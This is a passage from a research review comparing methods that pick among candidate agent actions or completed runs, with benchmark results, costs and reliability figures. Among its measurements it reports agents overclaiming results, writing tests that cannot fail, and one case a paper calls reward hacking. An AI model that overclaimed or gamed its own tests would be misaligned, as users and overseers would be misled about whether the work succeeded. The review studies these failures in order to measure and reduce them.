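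With only 98 tasks, the smaller differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is −0.7 to +10.2 points for pairwise self-judging and +1.4 to +12.9 points for the trained selector.

Pairwise judging also used far more tokens. With eight candidates, the selector wrote about 126,000 tokens per run, compared with 600 for listwise judging, because it explained every comparison. A version that answered only "A" or "B" did slightly better, at 56.1% without training and 59.2% with it. Short answers don't seem to be better in general, since they did worse with four candidates and with the 4B and 27B versions of TMAX. Asking the trained selector five times about each pair lowered the score from 57.1% to 53.4%.

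To train the selector, Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare about 118,000 pairs of candidate actions and explain its choices. They then trained a copy of TMAX-9B to reproduce the explanations and verdicts, a method called distillation, and did not change the generator. On new tasks, the copy's top choice matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 58% of the time, up from 39% before training. Agreement was higher in the first four turns (68%) than in turns 17 to 32 (54%), when there is more history to track.

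Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed the remaining disagreements and labelled 1,810 of them as clear mistakes by the trained selector. Two-thirds of these mistakes were about what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. The count is rough, because one model was judging disagreements with another and nobody executed the rejected actions.

### What selection changes in a run

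*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* tests the same idea on larger models. The generators were K2-Horizon-375B and Qwen3.6-35B. The selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and both chose from a list of candidates. Each configuration made four attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the table, results with selection are averages over the two selectors, and the ranges show the difference between the selectors.

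| Generator | Candidates | Solved | Wrong submission | Out of context | Turns | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 70 | 1× |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% | 41 | 3.6–3.9× |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3× |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 5.3% | 65 | 1× |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 6.0% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7× |
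| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 5.9% | 34 | 8.2–8.7× |

With selection, K2-Horizon almost stopped running out of context but submitted wrong answers about as often as before, while Qwen3.6 submitted far fewer wrong answers. Both hit the eight-hour time limit more often with eight candidates, since sampling and judging take time. With two candidates, the results were very similar to those of the plain agent.

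The runs took 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because the selectors rejected many unproductive actions. They also tended to choose actions that chain several commands together, which fits the same work into fewer turns. The total number of output tokens still rose steeply.

To separate the selector's effect from the generator's, the researchers compared each chosen action with a random draw from the same candidates. The selectors chose actions that edited a file, ran a test or installed a package more often than random selection did. They less often chose actions that only read something, and they avoided malformed tool calls.

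They didn't always prefer edits, though. In one run, Qwen3.6 was repairing a software package when a test failed, and all eight candidates described the failure as unrelated to the task. Five rechecked things that already worked. DeepSeek picked a candidate that read the failing code, and the run eventually passed. Three of the four plain runs on this task submitted work that failed the package's tests.

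In another run, Kimi-K3 wrongly accepted a submission. The task was to merge user data from three files and report conflicts under the names `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Five of the eight candidates wrote a script with these names but didn't run it. Kimi-K3 chose a candidate that wrote and ran its script in one step, but that script used the names `a`, `b` and `c`. The script crashed, and the agent fixed the crash, then checked the report against the same wrong names. Kimi-K3 accepted the submission because this check had passed. The plain agent solved the task in all four attempts.

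The paper also used a language-model judge to check 360 whole runs on 36 hard tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. The table lists five of them, with the share of runs that showed each. A slash separates the results for four and eight candidates.

| Behaviour | K2-Horizon alone | K2-Horizon with selection | Qwen3.6 alone | Qwen3.6 with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 24% | 10% / 8% | 42% | 26% / 24% |
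| Retrying without diagnosing the error | 17% | 6% / 6% | 44% | 22% / 22% |
| Insufficient testing | 11% | 13% / 7% | 49% | 30% / 30% |
| Writing tests that cannot fail | 18% | 18% / 23% | 58% | 44% / 41% |
| Overclaiming results | 28% | 31% / 30% | 69% | 56% / 50% |

Looping fell sharply for both generators. Testing improved and overclaiming fell only for Qwen3.6, which still overclaimed in at least half of its runs. The small increases for K2-Horizon could easily be due to chance. The share of runs with risky actions fell from 10% to about 3% for Qwen3.6 and rose from 3% to about 4% for K2-Horizon. Neither change was statistically significant, so these results are little evidence that selection prevents damage.

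The comparison has two weaknesses. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, so it might favour the behaviour it selects for. The researchers also chose tasks that K2-Horizon had failed at least once without a selector, which makes its plain runs look worse than usual. But even among failed runs, the share in which K2-Horizon repeated a failed command dropped from 33% to 10%, so the decline in looping isn't just a result of solving more tasks.

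Some of the decline probably comes from the selector's instructions to penalize actions that repeat something already shown not to work or that submit too early. Putting the same advice in the generator's prompt would be a good control and easy to run.

### Voting and contested steps

A majority vote over actions needs no judge. Lee and colleagues tested voting on websites with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Two actions can mean the same thing in different words, so another language model grouped equivalent candidates before the count. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, voting helped at first and then stopped helping:

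| Candidates per step | Solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million |

On many steps, nearly all the candidates agree, and more votes only repeat the same answer. On the difficult steps, the votes scatter.

With gpt-oss-120b itself as the judge, choosing among ten candidates at every step, the agent solved 44.0% of the tasks, barely more than with the vote. A judge could help with the difficult steps, but in one failed run it picked the tenth candidate when the other nine agreed. Following the majority on that task led to success.

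Lee and colleagues then counted how often the judge overruled a clear majority, defined as a lead of more than 70 percentage points over the runner-up in the vote. Runs succeeded 46.9% of the time with no such override, 36.6% with one, and 29.6% with two or more. The overrides may not have caused the failures, since longer runs have more steps where an override can happen and are probably harder to begin with.

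Their method, CATTS, calls the judge only on contested steps and otherwise follows the vote. It measures disagreement in one of two ways. The margin is the winner's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of votes for action a. A 9–1 split has a margin of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.33. A 4–3–3 split has a margin of 0.1 and an entropy of 1.09. The judge decides when the margin is low enough or the entropy high enough.

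With the best threshold, both versions solved 47.9% of the WebArena-Lite tasks, compared with 43.2% for voting. The margin version used 405,000 tokens per task, less than half as many as voting. Its runs were presumably shorter, since voting never uses a judge and skipping the judge therefore can't explain the difference. On GoBrowse, another set of web tasks, the margin version solved 90.4% and voting solved 88.0%.

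The researchers picked the best thresholds using the same tasks they reported results on, which inflates those results. CATTS solved an average of 45.6% of WebArena-Lite tasks across all the thresholds they tried.

The entropy-based version did best on WebArena-Lite with a threshold of 0.2, but ten votes that aren't unanimous always have an entropy of at least 0.33. By the published formula, it therefore sent every split vote to the judge, even a 9–1 split, and a unanimous vote leaves the judge nothing to choose. It should have behaved almost exactly like the version that used the judge at every step, yet it scored 47.9%, compared with 44.0% for that version. Chance may explain much of the gap. Protecting a consensus is sensible, but this experiment is weaker evidence for it than the headline figures suggest.

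### Checking only the doubtful actions

CATTS still samples ten candidates at every step. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation. Its agent proposes one action, and a small model with 4 billion parameters scores it. If the score is high, the scaffold executes the action. If it is low, the generator proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best one.

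The tests of this method used two generators on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. In the selective rows, the agent used the small model both to decide when to look for alternatives and to choose among them. Costs are relative to the plain agent's.

| Selection | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Every action, generator as judge | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
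| Every action, untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
| Doubtful actions, untrained small model | 76.9% | 1.20× | 73.6% | 1.17× |
| Doubtful actions, best trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in success. Judging every action at least doubled the cost and added little or nothing to success, while the best trained model asked for alternatives on fewer than 4% of steps. The cost figures are somewhat too low because they leave out the small model, which has to read every step.

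The gains of less than two points are harder to trust. The plain MiniMax score has a reported uncertainty of 1.4 points, and the researchers had tuned the thresholds for MiniMax on 202 of the 500 test tasks. Another trained version reached 76.9% while looking for alternatives on only 0.45% of steps, about once in every five runs. That gain could come from a few well-timed corrections or from chance.

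The timing of checks may matter more than their frequency. In a preliminary study, MiniMax judged its own candidates at only some steps. It solved 76.6% of the tasks when it checked only the closing stage, which covered 4% of steps, and 75.0% when it checked every fifth step, which covered 21%. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the order could change with more runs.

Telling the agent about the selector and asking it to propose a varied set of actions had a larger effect. The success rate fell to 70.2% with three candidates and 69.2% with five. The agent also moved differently from exploring the code to fixing it, and its runs were shorter, which did not help. Sampling candidates independently may produce less variety, but it doesn't change how the generator normally works.

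A trained selector can also make an agent worse if it chooses every action. On the 202-task subset, the agent with one trained selector solved 72.3% of tasks when the selector intervened rarely and 67.2% when it chose every action, compared with 68.5% for the plain agent. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the selector had learned from clearly different actions proposed by strong and weak models, but in use it had to choose among one model's candidates, which often differed only slightly.

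### Selection or a stronger model?

The largest gains in these experiments came from selectors that were much stronger than the generator. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's own competence rather than from generating several candidates. A chess grandmaster choosing among moves suggested by a beginner would likewise win more games than the beginner, because the grandmaster is better at judging moves.

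The effect of the judge is clearest in the listwise results for TMAX-9B, where only the judge changed and the generator, number of candidates and method of comparison stayed the same. TMAX-9B gained 1 point when it judged its own actions and 18 points when GPT-5.6 Sol judged them, so almost all of the larger gain depended on having a better judge.

When one model both generates and selects the candidate actions, no stronger model is involved. Most of the evidence on this setup comes from the experiments above. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) adds results for simulated household robots on two benchmarks, LangR and EB-ALFRED. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter model trained on household tasks, and the selector in this comparison was the same model without that training.

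| Model | Test | Alone | Selecting its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, pairwise | TerminalBench-Lite | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, pairwise | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 50.9% | 56.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 10 candidates | WebArena-Lite | 38.8% | 44.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | SWE-bench Verified | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LangR | 65% | 64% |
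| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | EB-ALFRED | 44% | 44% |

Three of these models gained about five points, and the others gained nothing. One of the three, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, so self-selection can help large models as well as small ones. The gains don't all come from the models' judgement, since a simple vote would have given gpt-oss-120b most of its improvement.

A selector weaker than the generator would be an even better test. Singhi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter selector on household tasks, including mistakes that OpenAI's o3 had generated for the purpose. It raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter generator on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38%. But the small model solved 44% of the tasks by itself once trained to act, so it was stronger than the generator at household tasks despite its size.

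Specialized training improved the selector in that study. With the small model as generator, the trained selector raised success from 65% to 71% on LangR and from 44% to 49% on EB-ALFRED, while the untrained one had added nothing. The selector usually had a good action to choose from, since at least one of ten candidates was correct 89% of the time on LangR, according to o3. But the selector learned partly from o3, just as the trained selectors for TMAX-9B and MiniMax learned from versions of GPT-5.6.

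The 4-billion-parameter model in *SWE-VERIFIER*, used without training from a larger model, is probably the best example of a weaker selector helping a stronger generator. When it checked only doubtful actions, MiniMax's score rose by 1.5 points and DeepSeek's by 1 point, though these gains are small enough to be due to chance.

Kang and colleagues don't report a run in which the strong selector, GPT-5.6 Sol, does the whole task by itself in the same scaffold. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* states that its selectors were not run alone in its scaffold, and it doesn't test a weaker selector either. Both selectors score above 80% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in public results from another scaffold, higher than any of the combined systems.

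Kimi-K3 wrote between 67,000 and 98,000 tokens per attempt to choose actions, while K2-Horizon used about 72,000 to attempt a task on its own. If Kimi-K3 can do the whole task with a similar number of tokens, there is little reason to pay for it only as a judge.

A better experiment would compare the generator alone, the selector alone, the generator choosing among its own candidates, and the two models together, on the same tasks with the same budget. It should also let the generator use that budget to reason longer about a single action, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test. If the two models together beat every alternative, it would be hard to attribute the result to the stronger model alone.

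## Experiments on choosing among completed runs

A selector can also choose among finished attempts. In run-level best-of-n, the scaffold makes n separate copies of the environment, and the agent attempts the whole task once in each. The selector picks one attempt to submit, and the scaffold deletes the rest. The selector can use the finished files, test results and full history of each attempt.

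Choosing among completed runs works well for code patches, because a repository is easy to copy and a patch doesn't affect users until someone merges it. It also works well on benchmarks, where researchers can launch each task from a stored image as many times as they need. It is harder on a user's live machine, because three agents working there at once would overwrite each other's files, and copying the machine would not copy the email account or company database it connects to. Payments are an even bigger problem, since deleting a run doesn't reverse them.

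### Scoring runs without ties

The obvious way to choose among completed runs is to have a language-model judge read and score each one, but the scores often tie. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary judge gave two runs the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, which leaves the choice between them to chance.

Their method breaks these ties with information that the judge has already computed. Before it writes a score, the model assigns a probability to every possible score token, and an ordinary judge keeps only the likeliest one. Suppose that on a five-point scale, one run gets a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, while another gets a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. An ordinary judge gives both a 5. The expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second run wins. In general,

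score = Σ p(v) × φ(v),

where p(v) is the probability of the score token v and φ(v) is its numerical value. Kwok and colleagues use a scale of 20 levels and average the result over repeated readings. They also average over three separate criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the right format, and whether its logs are free of errors.

Each change was judged by how often the verifier scored a successful run above a failed run of the same task. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

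| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probabilities of 20 score tokens instead of one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Average 16 readings instead of using one | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Combine three criteria instead of using one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The gains overlap, and even the best version gets more than a fifth of the pairs wrong. Finer scores also don't always break ties correctly. In one pair of runs on speeding up a database query, the ordinary judge scored both runs equally 88 times out of 100 and preferred the correct run the other 12 times. The expected score on 20 levels never tied, but it preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. This is still an improvement, because breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have made it right about 56 times.

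In the main test, GPT-5.5 attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench V2 five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the verifier. A single run solved 83.1% of the tasks on average, and the selected run solved 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks. Coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one run, was 92.1%, so selection achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. The paper also gives a coverage of 98.9%, but that figure pools runs from many models and scaffolds across the whole public leaderboard, so it isn't the ceiling for five runs of GPT-5.5.

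On SWE-bench Verified, the candidates were one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The selected patches solved 78.2% of the issues, compared with 76.8% for Opus alone. That is seven more issues out of 500, and it required running three models instead of one.

These gains are small, but they help show whether selection improves results only because a stronger model does part of the work. That might explain the gains in the experiments on single actions when GPT-5.6 Sol picks actions for a 9-billion-parameter model. It can't explain the improvement on Terminal-Bench, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is older, cheaper and almost certainly worse at these tasks than GPT-5.5.

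### A tournament for twenty runs

The verifier compares runs in pairs, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. With three criteria and eight readings of each, which is the paper's standard setting, comparing them all would take 4,560 readings for one task. Kwok and colleagues reduce this with the kind of tournament that Kang and colleagues used for single actions, in which a few strong candidates, called pivots, face all the others. With 20 runs and three pivots, the comparisons add up like this:

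1. The program arranges the runs in a random circle, and the verifier compares each run with its neighbours. This takes 20 comparisons. Every run appears once in first position and once in second, so a preference for either position cancels out on average.
2. The three runs with the best results become the pivots.
3. The verifier compares each of the other 17 runs with all three pivots, which takes 51 comparisons, and the pivots with each other, which takes three.
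4. The run with the best average result wins.

The total is at most 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, and fewer if the program skips pairs it already compared in the circle. For N runs and k pivots, the maximum is N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2.

A comparison doesn't simply produce a winner. If two runs have scores R₁ and R₂ between 0 and 1, the first receives

1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

of a win and the second receives the rest. Equal scores give half a win each. Even the largest possible difference gives the better run only 0.73 of a win, so one lopsided comparison can't decide the tournament. A good run that happens to have two strong neighbours in the circle may fail to become a pivot, but it still meets all three pivots afterwards and can overtake them.

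The tournament's saving in compute matters only for large pools. The five runs in the GPT-5.5 experiment make ten pairs, and comparing all ten takes no more compute than the tournament.

### A selector that runs its own checks

A verifier that only reads transcripts is limited to what the agent chose to do and record. If no run tested the invoice script on "3,50", no transcript shows what happens to that amount. Yuxuan Sun, Hao Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a selector that can run such a test itself. One model call lists the conditions for success from the task statement without seeing the attempt, so a weak attempt can't lower the standard. Other calls propose checks, run them on the finished files and review the results. A fixed program then places each attempt on a scale from "verified" to "refuted".

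The test used runs that Kwok and colleagues had released, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of run could affect the result only on the other 36.

| Selector | All 89 tasks | The 36 tasks with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna, written scores | 74 | 24 |
| Transcript verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, token probabilities | about 78 | about 28 |
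| Verifier that runs checks, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect selector | 86 | 36 |

The scoring favours the new method. Its ranking has only a few levels, so several runs can tie for first place, and the researchers counted a task as solved if any of the tied runs passed, although a real system would have to submit just one. In the fairest comparison, which uses the same model in both roles, the new method leads by six tasks, and some of that lead may come from this scoring rule.

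The verifier missed six tasks because of problems that come with running checks. On two, it used the agent's own finished work as the standard and approved a wrong run. On two others, it read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only correct run. On the last two, the test environment couldn't run the deciding checks, one of which needed an image-processing model.

The checks also found a fault in a run that the benchmark had accepted. The task was to write a fast program for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one for which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the task. The paper calls this reward hacking, but "bug" might be a better word because the matrix is extreme, combining entries near 10²³ with entries below 1. However, the agent's own stress test had reported a similar failure before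 the agent submitted the program.

### Selecting runs and reusing them

A finished run can be useful even if nobody submits it. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, first select among runs and then give what they contain to new ones:

1. The agent attempts the task 16 times in separate environments.
2. The model turns each run into a short structured summary of its main ideas, its progress and what went wrong.
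3. A knockout tournament compares the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, until four remain.
4. The agent makes 16 fresh attempts, each with the four summaries in its prompt.
5. A second tournament picks the final run from these 16.

In the preliminary tests, comparing summaries worked better than comparing full transcripts for both models on both benchmarks. Full transcripts contain a lot of repeated terminal output, which probably hides the differences that matter. Comparing runs in pairs also worked better than comparing them in larger groups, and using more than eight votes added little.

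The table gives the results for two of the five models.

| Model and benchmark | First 16 runs, average | Second 16 runs, average | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.94% | 76.04% | 77.60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.95% | 52.49% | 59.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 67.41% | 74.01% | 75.60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.62% | 50.00% | 56.82% |

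For Opus on SWE-bench Verified, the second round of runs added 5.1 points and the final selection added another 1.6. On Terminal-Bench, the two steps added 5.5 and 6.6 points. The gain from the second round should not be credited entirely to reusing summaries, because a tournament had already chosen which ones to pass on.

A smaller experiment on 100 SWE-bench issues separates the effect of reusing earlier runs from the effect of selecting which ones to reuse. Sonnet averaged 69.9% in the first round. When each new run received the summary of one earlier run, the average rose by only one point. Four randomly chosen summaries raised it by 5.2 points, and four chosen by tournament raised it by 8.2, so selection added three points. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern, with slightly smaller gains.

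Picking one of Sonnet's first 16 runs by tournament, without any reuse, did surprisingly well, scoring 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.6% on Terminal-Bench. The full procedure needed 16 more runs per task and solved only ten more issues out of 500 and two more terminal tasks out of 88. On a limited budget, it probably makes sense to stop after the first tournament.

Reusing summaries mainly makes the runs more consistent. Opus solved 209 of the 500 issues in all 16 runs before reuse and 350 afterwards, which raises pass^16 from 42% to 70%. The number of issues it never solved also rose. When all four summaries came from successful runs, 99.2% of the new runs succeeded, and when none did, only 0.1% succeeded. Difficulty explains part of this difference, since the issues without a successful summary are mostly the hard ones. But summaries can spread wrong ideas as well as right ones. If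 all four summaries for the invoice script include advice to strip every comma, the next 16 runs will probably do so too.

There were exceptions, such as the task gpt2-codegolf, which Opus solved in the second round after failing all 16 first attempts. New runs can therefore sometimes combine or correct what earlier ones tried.

### Choosing actions or choosing runs?

Most studies test only one kind of selection. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Shuang Sun, Guoxin Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the selector for both. It chose among three candidate actions at every turn in one condition and among up to three complete runs in the other. Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters generated the candidates, and the table averages scores across the three models.

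| Benchmark | Kind of task | No selection | Choosing actions | Choosing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Hard web searches | 35.5 | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| DeepSearchQA | Searches for lists of answers | 65.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to existing software | 34.1 | 37.2 | 38.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 27.1 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Doc2Repo | Writing a repository from scratch | 32.5 | 39.7 | 34.5 |
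| NL2Repo | Writing a repository from scratch | 15.8 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| Average | | 35.1 | 39.8 | 39.4 |

Choosing among completed runs did almost as well on average as choosing among actions. It did better on both search benchmarks with all three models, and worse on the two repository benchmarks, apart from one exact tie.

It is hard to tell which of three search queries will lead to the answer, but much easier to check a finished answer against the pages the agent found. Building a repository, however, takes many steps, and all three complete attempts may contain serious mistakes in different places. Choosing among completed runs means accepting one attempt with all its mistakes, while choosing among actions at each step can avoid some of them.

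Choosing actions had its clearest overall lead over choosing completed runs with the smallest generator, the 4-billion-parameter model, at 35.1 against 33.7. This may be because the selector was far stronger than that generator and, when choosing actions, could influence every turn. The paper's own method, which used a specially trained model to rewrite bad actions, beat both kinds of selection. Kang and colleagues combined the two kinds in *Mid-Harness*.

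### What a gained point costs

Running an agent 16 or 32 times for each task is expensive, and most of that work is discarded. The scaffold resends the history at every turn, so old tool output adds to the cost each time. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes each run cheaper by shortening the history with fixed rules whenever it passes a set length. The program leaves the latest turns intact, but in older ones it deletes tool results longer than 500 characters, cuts the agent's thoughts to 300 characters and reduces tool calls to a name and the main arguments. The agent can reopen a file if it needs the deleted contents again.

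On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the open model Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% of tasks with its full history, at $0.40 per task, and 61.4% with its history limited to 16,000 tokens, at $0.19. Only the saving exceeds the margin of error. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut success to 50.0%. Three shortened runs gained 10.5 points over one full run, at 1.9 times the cost, but a user can get that gain only with a selector that finds the successful run without the benchmark's hidden tests.

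Another approach is to stop bad runs early. The method in *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts several attempts and pauses them after a set number of turns. A judge then writes criteria for that task and stage, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug or found the responsible code. The judge scores every unfinished attempt against them, and the program extends only the best ones. After a few rounds, the agent completes a single attempt.

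The saving can be large because early turns use few tokens. If every turn adds the same amount of text and the scaffold resends all earlier text each time, total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The first 20 turns of a 100-turn run then use about 4% of its tokens, so eight 20-turn starts use about a third as many tokens as one complete run.

On SWE-bench Verified, a random run of Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 58.6% of issues and used 3.15 million tokens. The best method for choosing among eight complete runs solved 63.4% with 26 million tokens. Judging runs early, in rounds of 20 turns, solved 64.8% with 4 million tokens, and rounds of 60 turns solved 67.6% with 9 million. Early judging saved less with Qwen 3.6 27B, whose runs are much shorter. It needed 74% as many tokens to match the best method for choosing among complete runs.

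However, the judge could look up lessons that the researchers had derived from runs with known results on other issues in the same benchmark. They excluded only lessons from the issue being judged. A company would need its own collection of graded runs to do the same, and the lessons might be less useful on unfamiliar code.

The table compares several of these methods, with the cost of one ordinary run as the unit.

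| Method | Gain over one run | Extra cost, in runs | Extra runs per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five complete runs and a verifier (GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench) | 3.4 points | 4 | 1.2 |
| Selection and reuse, 32 runs (Opus 4.5, SWE-bench) | 6.7 points | 21 | 3.1 |
| Selection and reuse, 32 runs (Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench) | 12.1 points | 23 | 1.9 |
| Eight complete runs and a judge (Nemotron 3 Ultra, SWE-bench) | 4.8 points | 7.2 | 1.5 |
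| Early judging, 60-turn rounds (Nemotron 3 Ultra, SWE-bench) | 9.0 points | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Early judging, 20-turn rounds (Nemotron 3 Ultra, SWE-bench) | 6.2 points | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Three shortened runs (Kimi K2.6, Terminal-Bench) | 10.5 points | 0.9 | 0.09 |

These figures are rough. The first row is in runs, the next two are in agent steps, the early-judging study is in tokens, and the last row is in dollars. The first three rows exclude judging. Reuse would look even worse if the second round of runs weren't so short. With summaries in its prompt, Opus needed 14 steps per issue on SWE-bench instead of 41.

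A better selection method can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) studies web-search agents, whose answers are short enough to be put to a vote. Its method gives more weight to votes from runs whose reasoning matches the documents they retrieved. With four runs, it scored 65.9%, about the same as an older method based on the model's confidence scored with eight. With eight runs, it scored 71.1%, compared with 62.0% for a simple majority vote. The calculation takes under a millisecond per run.

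### Environments that nobody can copy

Many companies can't give each run its own copy of their systems. The data may be too large, or privacy rules may forbid copying it. These companies also can't do several runs in the live system, because if one run deletes a record, the others can no longer read it.

In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) simulate attempts instead of carrying them out. When the agent proposes an action, a second model predicts the result. This model may read from the real system but not change it. For a document edit, for example, it can fetch the current text, make the replacement with a short program and return the exact output. The agent then continues from the predicted result. Once several simulated attempts are complete, a selector picks one for execution.

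The simulator uses what it has just read to decide what to read next, which can save many reads in a large system. For example, a customer record might point to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to an exception. If each of these three steps has ten possible continuations, following the chain takes at most four reads. A method that must choose all its reads in advance would need around 900 to be right 90% of the time.

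The table shows success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator.

| Benchmark | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 62.0% | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| τ-bench, shop | 66.7% | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| AppWorld, hardest level | 33.3% | 45.0% | 63.6% |
| OfficeBench, tasks with three applications | 12.5% | 17.9% | 23.2% |

An earlier method that predicts each result from a single prompt scored only 9.7% on the shop tasks with one candidate and 19.3% with 16. The simulation is clearly better when it is based on reading the real system. The gains from adding candidates are harder to believe, because they are larger than almost any gain from selecting among real runs and look more like coverage than the results of an imperfect selector.

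A simulator with read access can look up an account balance, but it can only predict how a customer will reply to an email. If the actual reply is different, the real run may depart from the simulated one halfway through, after some of its actions have already taken effect.

A model can also simulate only the tests. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters predicts a test report for each finished patch without running any code. Choosing among eight runs by these reports raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier verifiers reached about 59.5% on the same runs. The verifiers' scores became less useful as the number of candidates grew, while the predicted reports kept improving the choice up to eight candidates.

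### Scores that laboratories report

Laboratories may use some of these methods to produce the benchmark scores they publish. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes running its agent several times in parallel and having the model check its own attempts. This raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. NVIDIA reports both the single-run scores and the higher ones, so readers can see how much the extra computation adds.

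Readers could infer very little about a single run from the higher number alone. Suppose a laboratory reported only that it reached 71.9% by selecting one of five attempts. If the selector was useless, a single run also succeeds 71.9% of the time. If the selector was perfect and all tasks were equally difficult, a single run succeeds only 22.4% of the time, since 1 − 0.776⁵ is about 0.72. Any rate in between is possible. Readers who plan to run the agent once therefore need pass@1, while those who plan to run it five times need to know whether they can use the laboratory's selector.

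A benchmark score can use many attempts per task without selecting among them. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using 5 to 15 samples per task. If a laboratory averages such samples, it estimates single-run performance more precisely without inflating the score.

Some papers report coverage, the success rate an agent would have with a perfect selector. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) labels its parallel scores as coverage and warns that they are an upper bound. On SpreadsheetBench, even perfect selection among repeated attempts would have raised GPT-5.5's success rate only from 50.5% to 54.8%, while giving the agent written instructions revised over several rounds of feedback raised it to 85.8%. Selection could add little because the model failed the same spreadsheets every time, leaving no correct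 attempt to choose.

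## Measurements from running the same task many times

A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time, as GPT-5.5 did on SpreadsheetBench, or different tasks on each run. Researchers have to repeat the same tasks to find out. A selector can help only if the failures vary between runs, because it then has correct runs to choose from. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to rely on in a single run, because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

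### Repeated runs of recent models

Researchers published many such measurements between August and November 2026. The table covers business workflows from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), desktop-computer tasks from *cua-speedrun* (2026), audits from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), and game programming from *GameLogicBench* (2026) and *OpenGameEval* (2026).

| Tasks | Model | Runs (k) | One run (pass@1) | At least one run (pass@k) | Every run (pass^k) |
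|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows, August | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
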